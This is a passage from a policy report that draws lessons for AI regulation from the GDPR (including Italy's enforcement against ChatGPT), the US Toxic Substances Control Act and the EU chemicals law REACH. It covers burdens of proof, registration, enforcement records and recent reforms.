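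The GDPR also removed some of the data economists would use to study its effects. Adobe, whose software measures website traffic, recorded about 12% fewer visits and sales from EU users after May 2018. Some of the missing users had stopped visiting, but others had refused to let Adobe record them. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver tried to separate the two effects and estimated a real loss of at least about 0.5%.

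These studies also provide limited evidence for choosing between horizontal and sectoral law, because Europe already had a general data protection law before 2018. They compare a weak general law with a stricter one, so they measure the effect of strictness and large fines. They don't show what Europe would have gained or lost by regulating health, finance and education separately. The most relevant finding for how broad a law should be is the burden on small companies, since a law for the whole economy covers many businesses that a sectoral law would not.

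#### The gains in privacy

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used records from Microsoft's cloud computing service. By the second year of the GDPR, European companies were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% tax on storing data. Collecting and keeping less data was one of the law's aims, so this counts as a gain in privacy as well as a cost to business.

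Other measures are weaker. Before the law took effect, Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish university students what they would pay for four of its rights, and estimated €6.50 a month per person. People don't always pay what they say they would. Annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in their awareness of privacy or sense of control over their data.

Counting data breaches doesn't help much either, because the GDPR made companies report them. DLA Piper found that reports rose by 22% in the latest year, to 443 a day. The increase might reflect more attacks or more attention to the duty to report.

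Johnson accepts the criticism that economists have documented the GDPR's unintended effects better than its intended ones. Venture deals and profit margins are easy to count, but nobody has a good measure of the harms the law prevented, such as blackmail that didn't happen because a company had deleted the data. The studies support the view that the GDPR was costly, especially for small firms, and that it reduced how much data companies kept, but they don't show whether the reduction was worth the cost.

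### Italy and ChatGPT

The GDPR was not written with chatbots in mind, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied it to ChatGPT. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order against the processing of Italians' data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored the service about four weeks later, after adding a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

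Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, needed no new statute to act on ChatGPT and didn't have to decide whether it was a medical, financial or educational product. It only had to find that OpenAI was processing personal data. Few regulators acted on the chatbot so soon, and the case is the best example in data protection of how a horizontal law can handle an unforeseen technology.

The Garante had much less success when it tried to penalise OpenAI. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without a proper legal basis, had not given people enough information, had no system for checking users' ages and had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 breach. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement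 in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026.

The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by an Italian law firm, the court decided the case on the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the breach happened, so any national authority could act against it. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority formally recognised on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its proceedings but nine months before it fined the company.

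The Garante argued that it could still punish conduct that had ended before that date, and it passed only the continuing problems to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that when a company gains a main establishment partway through a case, the one-stop shop applies and the file moves to the new lead authority. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

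The rule usefully stops several countries from judging the same conduct differently, but it also lets a company change its regulator in the middle of an investigation. ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of where to establish "a strategic lever for risk management", and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as proof of a structural weakness in European enforcement. Three years after the emergency order, the case has produced no lasting ruling on whether OpenAI could lawfully train ChatGPT on personal data, though Ireland may still take up the allegations.

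The GDPR applied to ChatGPT from its first day, but it was poorly enforced. Although the Garante's order quickly changed how OpenAI treated its users, the harder question, about training, was left unresolved between two authorities. CMS records another Italian fine connected with AI, of €5 million, so the OpenAI case isn't the Garante's only one involving AI.

### Proposals to amend the GDPR

The EU is now trying to lighten the law through two packages. The smaller one concerns the records that organisations must keep of how they process personal data. Small and medium-sized enterprises are already partly exempt from this duty. In May 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed extending the exemption to organisations with fewer than 750 employees, unless their processing was likely to create a high risk. The EDPB (2026) and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported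 the aim because the change was limited and did not affect the law's core principles.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, raised the limit. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* explains that, under the agreed text, companies with fewer than 1,000 employees that also meet a financial test may no longer need to keep the records, again provided that their processing is unlikely to create a high risk. Parliament adopted the package in November 2026. It will take effect once the Council also formally adopts it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

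The larger package, the Digital Omnibus, is more contentious. The Commission's November 2025 proposal sought to change the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Under a narrower definition, if a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the files to a software company that didn't have the key, the company could argue that it held no personal data and had no duties under the GDPR. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

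Only a horizontal law carries this risk. A narrower definition of personal data in the GDPR would remove protection in every sector at once, whereas a loophole in HIPAA affects only health records.

In October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing definition and added standards for data in which an organisation has replaced names with codes. They also want to let developers use sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards, and to clarify the legal ground for using personal data in training generally. These changes to the law would resolve part of what the Garante tried to settle with a fine.

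The Commission had also proposed that companies report only those data breaches that are likely to put people at high risk, and do so within 96 hours instead of 72. DLA Piper thinks authorities would welcome fewer reports, because they have more than they can handle. But regulators would no longer learn of many small incidents, which could widen the aggregation gap. The Commission wanted companies to report through a single EU portal, but the Council prefers national ones.

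Parliament hasn't yet agreed its own position, and talks with the Council can't start until it does. Its members have proposed over 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to *Ranking* (2026) by noyb, a campaign group that opposes many of the changes. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that businesses find the wider drive to cut regulation too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far. As of early December 2026, the old text of the GDPR still binds companies.

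### Harms that involve no personal data

The GDPR applies in every sector, but only to personal data. In the earlier example, a bank, a hospital and a criminal all use the same frontier model. Under the GDPR, the bank's loan applicants can object to a decision that a machine makes about them, and the hospital must protect the patient information it types into the model. The law does very little about the criminal's hacking software, because code that exploits a flaw in a server isn't information about a person.

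The GDPR does help by regulating the organisations that criminals attack. Organisations must keep personal data secure, and Meta received two of the ten largest fines on CMS's list for failing to do so. If a criminal breaks into a hospital's systems and copies its patient files, the hospital must report the breach and may have to pay if its security was inadequate. Copying the files is also unlawful processing, but a fine from a privacy regulator is unlikely to deter a criminal.

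The GDPR does not require a model's developer to find out whether the model can write attack code, or to do anything about it. The developer's duties concern the personal data in its training set and in its users' conversations, and an impact assessment covers the risks of processing that data. A developer could remove every name from its training data, answer every deletion request on time, and still release a model that helps people break into the computer systems of power stations. A regulator that wanted to stop such a model, as Italy's briefly stopped ChatGPT, would have to find a privacy fault to justify the order.

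The same limit applies when a model helps someone make biological weapons or a foreign state steals a model, unless personal data is involved. The proposed amendments wouldn't change this, since they concern which data the law covers and how companies may use it. The drafters of a horizontal AI law have to choose what will trigger its duties. The GDPR's trigger works in any industry, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is.

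## The US Toxic Substances Control Act: a general law with exclusions

A horizontal law can also base regulation on danger. In October 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical in almost any industry if it presents an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Russell Train, who then led the agency, called it one of the most important pieces of "preventive medicine" legislation Congress had ever passed, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, a history by former staff. Over the next four decades, the EPA rarely used its power to restrict chemicals.

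### What the Act covers and leaves out

Most other federal laws regulate a chemical at one stage of its life cycle. The Clean Air Act, for instance, limits what a factory may release, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects its workers. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), TSCA lets the EPA control a chemical's production, sale, use and disposal. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, investigates federal programmes for Congress.) The Act covers solvents, dyes, plastics, cleaning products and paints, among other things.

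Congress excluded from TSCA eight kinds of product that other statutes regulate: pesticides, tobacco, nuclear material, firearms and ammunition, food, food additives, drugs and cosmetics. TSCA is therefore a general law for whatever remains, and it can cover a chemical in one use but not in another. For example, it applies to the solvent methylene chloride when a furniture restorer strips paint with it, but food law applies when a company uses it to decaffeinate coffee.

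### Sixty-two thousand chemicals that nobody had to test

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979. The agency listed them in an inventory, and companies could go on selling them. The 1976 Act didn't specifically require the EPA to review any of them.

To require a company to test one of these chemicals, the EPA had to issue a formal rule and find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment might be exposed to a lot of it. But the best evidence of risk usually comes from tests, so the agency often needed test results before it could require testing. GAO reported that a test rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost the EPA between $68,500 and $234,000. Companies had to report evidence of substantial risk if they came across it, but they had no general duty to look for it.

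By 1994 the EPA had reviewed about 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or 2%. It considered over 16,000 chemicals to be of possible concern because of their structure and the amounts produced. The EPA was reviewing about 100 more chemicals each year, and at that rate it would have needed about 160 years to review those 16,000.

The rules for new chemicals were stricter, but they didn't require premarket approval. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began production, and could then proceed unless the agency intervened. Since the notice rarely contained much test data, the EPA predicted a chemical's effects from those of tested chemicals with a similar molecular structure. A 1993 study compared these predictions with test results that the European Union required for new chemicals. The predictions were sometimes inaccurate, particularly for physical properties such as vapour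 pressure, which affects how much of a chemical people breathe in.

Access to the information was also limited. A consulting firm found in 1992 that companies had claimed that some information was confidential in more than 90% of the notices it examined. State health officials couldn't see confidential material, even when they were dealing with the chemical it concerned.

### Ten years on asbestos

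Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, since breathing its dust can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. Manufacturers used it in insulation, cement and brake linings because it resists fire. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency issued a three-stage ban on most asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life.

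Manufacturers and others sued, and in October 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the asbestos ban. According to Leary's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Major Parts of Federal Asbestos Ban* (1991), the court sent the stages due in 1993 and 1996 back to the EPA but left in place the parts already in effect.

The court accepted that asbestos is toxic. Its objections were to how the EPA had justified the ban:

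- **Weaker measures.** The Act told the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection. The court found that the agency hadn't properly considered measures short of a ban. To justify the ban, the EPA would have had to show that lighter measures, such as warning labels, wouldn't be enough.
- **Late evidence.** For some products, the EPA had estimated people's exposure largely from data on similar products. It announced this method only after the public hearings had closed, so the companies had no chance to challenge it.
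- **The standard of proof.** Courts ordinarily uphold a federal rule unless it is "arbitrary and capricious". TSCA requires "substantial evidence" in the record as a whole. In the court's opinion, Judge Jerry Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, treated this as a stricter test that puts a considerable burden on the agency.

The court also criticised the EPA for not letting companies cross-examine all of its witnesses, but wouldn't have overturned the rule for that alone.

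GAO counted nine chemicals that the EPA had regulated in almost 18 years under the Act, four new and five existing. Congress had chosen one of the five itself, because the Act named PCBs, a group of chemicals once common in electrical equipment. In 2009 GAO still counted only five existing chemicals, and noted that the EU and several other countries had largely banned asbestos. By 2013 the inventory held tens of thousands of chemicals, but GAO's testimony that year, *Chemical Regulation*, gave the same figure of five. Rothschild (2024) writes that many people came to consider the Act a "dead letter" after the asbestos ruling.

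### The 2016 amendments

In 2016 Congress rewrote much of the Act, partly because of long-standing concerns that the EPA couldn't get information or control dangerous chemicals. In *TSCA Chemical Safety a Sisyphean Journey*, Bergeson and Engler (2026) list the "least burdensome" wording and the difficulty of requiring tests among the old law's most debilitating limits. Congress removed that wording and let the EPA order the tests it needs for a review without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous.

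The EPA must now review existing chemicals by set deadlines and restrict those that present an unreasonable risk. It considers cost when it chooses the restriction, but not when it decides whether the risk is unreasonable. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the EPA found that 1,2-dichloroethane, mainly used to make a raw material for plastic, presents an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 uses. The EPA found no such risk to consumers or the general population. Its next step is to write a rule for those 15 uses.

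Congress changed the rules for new chemicals more radically. The EPA must now decide whether a new chemical is safe before a company may start making it, whereas previously the company could go ahead if the EPA did nothing. For existing chemicals, however, the EPA must still prove the risk, and courts still require substantial evidence.

The agency has struggled with the extra work. In 2023 GAO found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals since 2016. From 2017 to 2022 it typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals on time. It had trouble recruiting and training enough staff.

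### What the EPA has restricted since, and what is left

By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued restrictions on several well-known hazards. Courts and the Trump administration have since put many of them in doubt.

| Chemical | Restriction | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | Ban on several remaining uses | In force; a court dismissed all challenges in November |
| Methylene chloride, a solvent | Ban on 40 of 53 uses, with exposure limits for the other 13 | A court struck it down in September |
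| Perchloroethylene, a solvent | Ban on all consumer uses and many commercial ones | The EPA plans to amend it and has delayed worker protections |
| Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent | Limits on workers' exposure | The EPA plans to amend it and has delayed worker protections |
| Trichloroethylene, a solvent | Ban | The EPA was reconsidering it in March |
| DecaBDE, a flame retardant | Restrictions that leave out some waste and recycling | In force, but a court told the EPA to tighten it or justify the omissions |

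The delays are substantial. Private facilities were supposed to meet the new exposure limit for perchloroethylene by March 2026, but Borst (2026), in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, reports that they now have until September 2027. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), in mid-2026 the EPA still had to issue final rules for three chemicals and propose rules for fourteen more.

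#### The methylene chloride ruling

The methylene chloride case was the first court test of a restriction under the new mandate. In 2020, the EPA examined 53 uses of the solvent and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The agency later replaced those findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. Its 2024 rule restricted all 53 uses, apparently including the six it had earlier cleared.

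On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule. According to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the court required the EPA to judge each use separately. The court also found too little evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. The rule would have limited exposure over an eight-hour day to 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard. The EPA may set stricter limits than OSHA's, but it must show why they are needed.

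The same court had rejected the asbestos ban 35 years earlier, and it applied the same standard of substantial evidence. Removing the words "least burdensome" hadn't made a broad restriction safe from challenge. But in May 2025 the EPA had also told the court that it would no longer defend two of the positions behind its rule (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025)), and at the hearing the judges questioned policies the agency had abandoned. Part of the loss may therefore be due to a change of government.

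The substantial-evidence standard can also work against industry. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, found that the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving decaBDE unregulated in recyclable plastics, waste, wastewater and sewage sludge.

#### The asbestos ban survives

The asbestos ban fared better, though for a procedural reason. Industry groups argued that it went too far, while a union and public health groups argued that it didn't go far enough. On 19 November 2026, Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026) dismissed all their petitions in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* because none had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The court didn't consider the merits and declined to discuss what the methylene chloride ruling would mean for future cases. The ban on chrysotile asbestos is in force 47 years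 after the EPA began work on an asbestos rule, but no court has approved the agency's reasoning.

#### Proposals to narrow the Act

The EPA has also been trying to narrow its own reviews. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would let the agency leave out uses and exposures it considers unlikely to cause unreasonable risk. This would save work, but it could also hide a risk from many small exposures combined. One advantage of a general chemicals law is that a single agency can assess those exposures together.

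The Senate has been considering an overhaul of the Act. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged senators in August 2026 not to weaken it. Aidala's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Their win probably makes a bill to loosen the law harder to pass in the next Congress.

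### Referring risks to other agencies

TSCA overlaps with many other laws, and section 9 sets out which should come first. If the EPA concludes that another agency could prevent or sufficiently reduce a chemical's risk under its own law, the EPA must send that agency the information. The other agency must then begin to regulate the chemical or publish its reasons for not doing so. If the EPA could deal with the risk under another law it administers, such as the Clean Air Act, it must use that law unless it finds that acting under TSCA is in the public interest.

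In principle, this is a good way to close an aggregation gap. One agency looks at a chemical in all its uses, and a specialist regulator can't simply ignore that agency's warning. But GAO found in 1994 that the EPA generally read TSCA to mean that other laws should be preferred, which contributed to the small number of restrictions. The other laws could limit pollution and some exposures, but they lacked TSCA's flexibility to ban or restrict a chemical at any stage from production to disposal. Some EPA staff thought the agency should have used TSCA more.

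One early count suggests that referrals were occasional. GAO looked at 16 chemicals for which the EPA had finished reviewing test data. The EPA planned no further action on eight, in seven cases because the results were negative. It referred four others, which had shown adverse effects, to other agencies, including OSHA, or to other offices within the EPA. Fewer than four may therefore have gone to another agency.

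Business groups now cite the need to work with other agencies as a reason to strike down the EPA's rules. In the methylene chloride case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the EPA had unreasonably refused to coordinate with OSHA (*U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, 2024). *Chamber Tells 5th Circ. EPA Asbestos Ban Goes Too Far* (Curley, 2026) reports that the Chamber made a similar complaint about the asbestos ban in January 2026. Industry has an obvious interest in which agency regulates a solvent when OSHA's limit is more than twelve times as high as the EPA's. A duty to refer risks to another agency helps only if that agency has the powers and the will to deal with them.

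### Wide scope, with the burden on the regulator

For its first forty years, TSCA's main weakness was enforcement. It covered asbestos and tens of thousands of other substances, but this wide scope did little good because the EPA had to assemble the evidence, show that the benefits of a restriction outweighed its costs and then persuade a court. A law that covered every frontier AI model would have the same weakness if the regulator had to show that a model was dangerous before seeing the developer's test results.

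The burden of proof explains only part of the Act's record. The EPA's preference for other statutes, which came from the Act's structure, also kept the number of restrictions down, and staff shortages and changes of administration have mattered too. The record doesn't show that general laws fail, and a broad law doesn't have to put the burden on the regulator. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, is also broad but puts much more of the burden on companies. American drug law puts it on companies within a single sector.

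The burden of proof also determines who is harmed when a regulator is short of staff. When the EPA is late in reviewing an existing chemical, companies keep selling it and workers keep breathing it in. A company with a new chemical has to wait for a late review, even if the chemical is harmless or would replace a more dangerous one.

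## Registration before sale: the EU chemicals regulation REACH

Under REACH, the European Union's general chemicals law, anyone who wants to make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year must first register it and supply data on its hazards, with some exceptions, such as polymers. The American law of 1976, by contrast, let companies go on selling old chemicals that nobody had tested. REACH is named for the law's four steps: registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It has been in force since June 2007, according to GHS Pictograms, a reference site on chemical labelling. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki runs most of it.

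REACH covers chemicals already on the market as well as new ones. Companies had until 31 May 2018 to register what they were already selling, with earlier deadlines for the largest volumes. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over* reports nearly 90,000 registrations by the last deadline, covering about 21,500 substances. Registrations outnumber substances because each company registers for itself, even when others sell the same substance.

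### A solvent made at 500 tonnes a year

Suppose a company plans to make 500 tonnes of a solvent a year and sell it to paint, cleaning and electronics firms. It must first ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered the solvent. If so, ECHA passes on the other companies' contact details, as GHS Pictograms' *REACH registration step by step* explains. The companies then file most of their data jointly and share the results of animal tests.

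The data a company owes depend on how much it makes. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| Tonnes a year | Examples of the data required |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Basic physical properties, skin irritation and allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 or more | A 28-day study of repeated doses, a first screen for harm to reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
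| 100 or more | A 90-day study, a study of harm to the developing foetus, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Longer and more detailed studies of reproduction and development |

At 500 tonnes, the company must provide everything in the first three rows, along with a chemical safety report. If the solvent is hazardous, the company must estimate in the report how much of it people and the environment will be exposed to in each use, and explain how to keep that exposure safe.

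ECHA has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete, and the company can start production if the agency raises no objection. Registration isn't approval, because ECHA doesn't judge the quality of the tests at this stage. The company needn't have finished the most demanding tests, those in the bottom two rows. It sends ECHA a proposal for them and runs them only once ECHA decides it should, partly to avoid needless animal experiments. The solvent can be on sale in the meantime. REACH's rule, often summed up as "no data, no market", is therefore looser for long-term studies than for cheap ones.

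In the evaluation step, ECHA examines some dossiers closely and can order companies to fill gaps. National authorities also evaluate substances that worry them and can ask for tests beyond the standard list.

If the tests show that the solvent damages fertility, the authorities can list it as a "substance of very high concern". This category includes chemicals that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and those that persist in the environment and build up in living things. According to Safic-Alcan, a chemicals distributor, suppliers must start telling customers about the substance as soon as it is listed, but listing doesn't ban it. The EU may later move it to a second list with a "sunset date", after which nobody can use it without the European Commission's authorisation. To get this, the electronics firm or its supplier would have to show that it controlled the risk adequately,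 or that the benefits outweighed the risk and no suitable alternative existed. An authorisation covers one use for a limited time.

To restrict the solvent, a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, has to show that it poses an unacceptable risk that calls for action across the EU. One ECHA committee assesses the risk, another the economic effects, and the Commission decides together with the member states. The decision might ban the solvent in household cleaners but allow it in electronics factories if exposure stays below a set limit. REACH therefore shifts the burden of proof to companies at registration, while regulators still bear it for most chemicals when restricting their use. But a European authority that proposes a restriction already has the companies' test results, which the EPA often lacked.

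### Describing the uses of a chemical

The maker of a solvent can't judge whether the solvent is safe without knowing how customers use it. A worker who wipes a circuit board with a damp cloth breathes in far less of it than one who sprays paint in a closed room. The maker therefore asks its customers how they use the solvent, often through their trade associations, and lists the uses it is willing to support.

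For each of these uses, the maker of a hazardous solvent writes an "exposure scenario", which sets out the conditions under which the use is safe. The scenario for spraying might specify the concentration of solvent in the paint, the length of a shift, the ventilation and the type of gloves. The maker attaches the scenarios to the safety data sheet it sends to customers. The paint firm must follow the conditions for its own mixing, and pass the relevant ones on to the businesses that spray its paint.

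Now suppose the electronics firm starts cleaning circuit boards in a heated bath, when the maker's scenario covers only wiping at room temperature. Heat makes more of the solvent evaporate, so the bath falls outside the description. The firm has several options:

- It can go back to wiping, or find a supplier whose scenario covers heated baths.
- It can tell the maker about the bath in writing and ask it to support the use. The maker then has to assess it. If the maker can't support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why to both ECHA and the firm, and put the reasons in the safety information it supplies.
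- It can write its own chemical safety report and report the use to ECHA. A firm might prefer this because its supplier has refused, or because it wants to keep its process secret.

The firm has six months from receiving the registered solvent's data sheet to report its use to ECHA, and twelve months to complete its own safety report. If it uses less than a tonne a year, it can skip the safety report, but it must still notify ECHA and control the risk. A customer that discovers a new hazard, or finds that the recommended gloves dissolve, must also tell its supplier.

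All this depends on people writing clear scenarios and reading them. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, a consultancy's summary of ECHA's report on 2021–2025, lists the need for clearer communication tools among the remaining problems.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

Of the chemicals rules, this one most closely matches the relationship between a model's developer and the firms that build on its model. Under a similar AI law, a developer would state which uses it had tested and what safeguards each one needed. A hospital that wanted to use the model for an untested purpose, such as calculating drug doses, would either ask the developer to assess that use or do the assessment itself and tell the regulator. One regulator would then hear about unplanned uses in every sector, which would help to close the aggregation gap.

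The parallel between chemicals and AI models is weakest on testing. A solvent is the same molecule in a paint shop and an electronics factory, so one toxicity study is valid for every customer and only the exposure varies. But fine-tuning and prompting change how a model behaves, so a hospital that adapts one has in effect made a slightly different substance, and the developer's test results may not apply to it.

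The hospital is also less able to do its own assessment. The electronics firm can measure the vapour above its bath with an instrument, but the hospital has no comparable instrument for detecting a tendency to deceive in a model, or a malfunction that an attacker planted in the training data. And it would be hard to say which uses fall outside the description. A solvent has a limited number of industrial uses, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model could write "answering questions and drafting text" and cover nearly everything.

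Tonnage doesn't translate well to AI either. It works as a rough measure of exposure to a chemical because a company that makes 500 tonnes can't expose people to more than that. But a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies, so training compute, the usual threshold in AI laws, is a poor guide to how many people will use the model.

REACH also depends on customers wanting to use the chemical safely. A criminal who uses an AI model to write hacking software won't report an unsupported use. A separate EU law limits who may buy chemicals that can be made into bombs. AI developers can watch for misuse and cut off an account, at least when customers use a model through the developer's own servers, whereas a chemical company can't take back a solvent it has sold.

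### What the companies sent in

According to ChemRadar's summary, there were about 18,900 first-time registrations in 2021–2025, or roughly 3,800 a year. Only 361 a year were for new substances. Over the five years, ECHA checked more than 10,000 dossiers for compliance and issued 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 further pieces of information.

Dividing the number of those decisions by the number of dossiers gives a deficiency rate of 12%, which is probably too low because one decision can apply to several companies that registered the same substance. In 2018, ECHA found important gaps in about three quarters of the dossiers it checked, but this share is probably too high for dossiers in general because the agency selects ones it suspects are deficient.

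Companies also neglect their dossiers after filing them. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists poor data and late updates among the obstacles to evaluating chemicals. An AI register that relied on companies to update it would go out of date much faster, because developers release new versions of their models every few months, while a solvent's properties don't change from year to year.

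Some importers don't register their substances at all. *REACH Regulation* (2026), a Council of the EU background note for environment ministers, reports that the latest inspection campaign made 2,603 checks in 29 countries. Importers had failed to register a third of the substances inspected in imported mixtures. Of the restricted substances checked, 16% broke the rules. The campaign was targeted, so these rates may not hold for the whole market, but they still show a large enforcement gap in a law whose main sanction is exclusion from the market. Parcels that consumers order online from abroad are particularly hard for inspectors to check.

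### From concern to restriction

The list of substances of very high concern had 253 entries in April 2026, some of which cover groups of chemicals. The newest entries include n-hexane, which firms use in coatings and cleaning agents, according to *What's happening?* (2026), an update from the compliance company Landbell Group.

REACH's list of restrictions had 77 entries in June 2025, according to GHS Pictograms, though the EU had adopted many of them under an older directive that REACH replaced. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions since 2022 and six more in the final stages. By comparison, the EPA restricted five existing chemicals in its first 33 years under the American law.

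Each restriction still takes years. NMP, a solvent that can harm unborn children, has much the same customers as the solvent in the example, including makers of paints, cleaning products and electronics. The Netherlands proposed a restriction in August 2013. The Commission adopted it in April 2018, and most users had to comply from May 2020, almost seven years after the proposal. Firms that coat electrical wires had until 2024.

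The NMP restriction relies on REACH's system for communicating uses. The restriction sets a maximum exposure for workers, which suppliers must use in their safety reports and data sheets and which users must not exceed. Without registration, the authorities would have had to create a way to reach those users.

#### Costs and benefits

In 2003 the Commission predicted that REACH would cost industry between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years, and might bring health benefits of €50 billion over 30 years. The benefit figure was only an illustration, because it rested on an assumption about how much disease chemicals cause. In 2021 ECHA published a narrower estimate for restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020, with health benefits of €2.1 billion a year and costs of €0.5 billion.

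ECHA helps run the system it was assessing, and it couldn't put a monetary value on every effect. Its estimate also leaves out the cost of registration, which companies pay even if their chemicals turn out to be harmless. The estimate is decent evidence that the restrictions were worth having, but it is weak evidence on whether the EU asks for the right amount of data.

### Seventy other laws

REACH is about as horizontal as a chemicals law can be, but it has always applied alongside other chemicals laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists 70 legal acts, including REACH, under which companies or authorities produce data on chemicals, and four more on medicines. Some, such as the law on restoring nature, only touch on chemicals, but the list also includes separate laws on pesticides, toys, cosmetics, batteries, drinking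 water, food packaging and the exposure of workers.

Many of these laws exist for good reasons. A water company that knows a solvent damages the liver still needs to know how much of it may remain in tap water, and a toymaker needs to know how much a child might swallow by chewing a toy. Pesticides and medicines need approval before sale, a stricter rule than REACH applies to an ordinary solvent. Several of the laws are also older than REACH, and the EU kept them.

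Different bodies assess the same substance. ECHA examines industrial chemicals, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) examines what ends up in food, and the European Medicines Agency examines drugs. Companies send data to each in different formats and under different confidentiality rules, so no authority has a clear view of what the others know.

The bodies can also disagree. When the Netherlands proposed to restrict NMP, the EU already had a workplace air limit of 40 milligrams per cubic metre, based on the advice of a scientific committee outside ECHA. ECHA's own committee thought the safe level was 10. The two committees had to work out their differences, and the final figure was 14.4. ECHA took over the other committee's job in 2019.

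#### One substance, one assessment

In November 2025 the EU adopted three laws to deal with this problem, under the slogan "one substance, one assessment". The first sets up a common platform, run by ECHA, for data held by the EU's agencies and the Commission. Authorities will be able to see all of it, including information that companies have marked as confidential. ECHA has until the start of 2029 to add the main datasets. For now, the platform covers medicines only partly.

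From late 2027, companies and laboratories will also have to notify the authorities of the safety studies they commission to meet EU rules. Companies will find it harder to leave out a study with an unwelcome result, because the regulator will know the study exists. Failing to notify a study won't keep a product off the market, but member states must set penalties for it. An AI law could easily borrow this rule. If a developer had to notify a regulator before testing a model for dangerous abilities, the regulator would notice if it published only the reassuring tests.

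The platform includes an early warning system for new risks. The European Environment Agency will gather signals from other agencies and national authorities in a yearly report. Authorities should then consider acting on the risks identified in the report, and justify any decision not to act. This makes the agency responsible for closing the aggregation gap, but leaves the power to act with the existing authorities.

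*Regulation (EU) 2025/2457 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) requires EFSA to look out for conflicts between its opinions and those of other scientific bodies, and to try to resolve them. If it can't, the two bodies must publish a joint report explaining why they differ. When EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a substance meets the criteria for a hazard, the Commission can ask ECHA to propose a single classification for the whole EU.

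The same regulation gives ECHA the job of writing guidelines on certain hazardous substances in medical devices. The third law, which applies from August 2027, gives ECHA the scientific work on restricting chemicals in electronics, according to CIRS Group's *EU Transfers Partial Scientific and Technical Tasks of RoHS to ECHA*.

The reform combines the evidence but keeps the laws separate. They can still set different limits for the same chemical in a toy and a water pipe, as they should if people are exposed to it in different ways. It is too early to judge the reform's results because its first two laws took effect only in January 2026.

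### The revision that the Commission dropped

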